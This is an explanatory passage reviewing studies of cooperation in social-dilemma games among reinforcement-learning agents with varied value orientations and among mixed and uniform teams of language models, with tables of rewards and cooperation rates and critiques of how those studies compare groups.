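The agents played two video games in groups of five, drawn from populations of 30. In HarvestPatch, they ate apples that grew back only if other apples remained nearby, so a fully harvested patch never regrew. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a river. For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations (four each at 0°, 45° and 90°) and 80 mixed ones with average angles from 15° to 75°.

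The median agent earned more in the mixed populations, with 27.8 compared with 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 compared with 4.2 in Cleanup. The results for total rewards are less clear. In the table below, an equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same, and 0 means one agent earned everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
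|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

Only the first two rows compare uniform and mixed populations with the same average angle. The difference in HarvestPatch is small relative to the variation between populations, and in Cleanup both kinds of population earned almost nothing. The mixed populations did best at an average of 75°, but McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so the angle itself could explain that result.

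Because the uniform altruists all aimed to let others have the apples, a few collected most of the rewards while the rest worked for them. Some variation in goals may prevent this, but a uniform population at 75° might also have avoided it. A more direct test compares populations with the same average angle but different spreads. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread slightly raised the median reward in populations with high average angles. In Cleanup, the researchers found no significant effect of this kind.

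*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) examines behavioural differences among such agents that affect the course of the whole group, but a group can behave in varied ways without cooperating more. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) cites a study in which wealth inequality, which harmed people in the threshold games, also made it harder for reinforcement learners to reach a shared target.

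### Mixed groups of language models

Few studies compare mixed groups of language models with uniform ones, and any such comparison must account for large differences in how much the models cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found cooperation rates of 69% to 71.5% for four Anthropic models and 1.5% to 6.3% for two small OpenAI models. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), cooperation levels also differed markedly between models on the same network with the same payoffs.

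If half of a group's agents cooperate 70% of the time and the other half 4%, the group's rate is 37% even if mixing changes no agent's behavior. To isolate the effect of mixing, a study should therefore compare the mixed group's rate with the average rate of uniform groups, each made up of copies of one member.

Some studies that seem relevant do not make this comparison. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran every possible match-up of six models in *CoopEval*, but their main results average mixed and same-model match-ups together. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) mixed aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, but a single model wrote all the strategies in each population.

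*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for mixed and uniform groups of eight agents on a network. Cooperating cost an agent five cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour ten. After each of 16 rounds, the agents could add or drop links. Each mixed group had two agents from each of four small models (Llama3, Mistral, Gemma3 and Phi3), and each uniform group used only one of these models.

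| Starting network | Average cooperation in the four uniform groups | Cooperation in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Small-world (a ring with some links moved) | 63% | 66% |
| Barabási–Albert | 72% | 70% |
| Random | 76% | 76% |

Mixing the models made almost no difference to overall cooperation, but it did affect individual models. On the small-world network, Gemma3 cooperated 19% of the time among copies of itself and 44% in the mixed group, while the other three models cooperated slightly less than in their uniform groups. Each group had only eight agents and variation between runs was not reported, so differences of two or three percentage points mean little.

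The results also provide little evidence about the effect of uneven degrees. In the mixed groups, agents started with about six neighbours on the small-world network, 3.5 on the Barabási–Albert network and 2.5 on the random one. Cooperation may have been highest on the random network simply because agents there had the fewest neighbours to make sacrifices for.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of mixing models depends on the task. The study used more complicated versions of Cleanup and of Commons Harvest, which is similar to HarvestPatch. Agents in both games had to discover hidden rules over five trials. The mixed team had one agent from each of five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, and the open-source models Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The study compared this team with five single-model teams, each made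 up of five copies of one of these models, using three sets of hidden rules per game.

In the cleaning game, the mixed team collected more apples than any of the uniform teams except Claude's. Claude did a growing share of the cleaning and earned far less than in its own uniform team, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. This shows that one cooperative agent can sustain a public good for the others. It doesn't show that mixing itself helps, because a mixed team can beat most uniform teams and still collect less than their average. For example, if Claude's uniform team collected 100 apples and the other four collected 20 each, the average would be 36, and a mixed team that collected 30 would fall below it.

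In the harvesting game, adding Claude did not help preserve the apples. The mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the teams made up of just one of the other four models, and much sooner than the all-Claude team. In the mixed team, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow and wrote in one of its notes, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast."

A separate experiment with one model, GPT-6-Luna, helps explain the contrast. Guo and colleagues instructed some copies to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. In the cleaning game, a lone cooperator earned more than an agent in a team where everyone defected, because apples grow only if someone cleans. In the harvesting game, defectors earned more than cooperators no matter how many of the other agents cooperated. A cooperator among defectors therefore has a selfish reason to keep cleaning, but none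 to leave apples for others to eat.

Even copies of the same model can behave very differently. In one trial of the cleaning game with a uniform GPT-6-Luna team, one agent ate 39 apples without cleaning, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing. Claude agents also gave up restraint when all their partners were copies of the same model. Their uniform team preserved the orchard longest in the second trial, but from the third trial on, almost all of the agents concluded that holding back was pointless because the others would strip the trees anyway.
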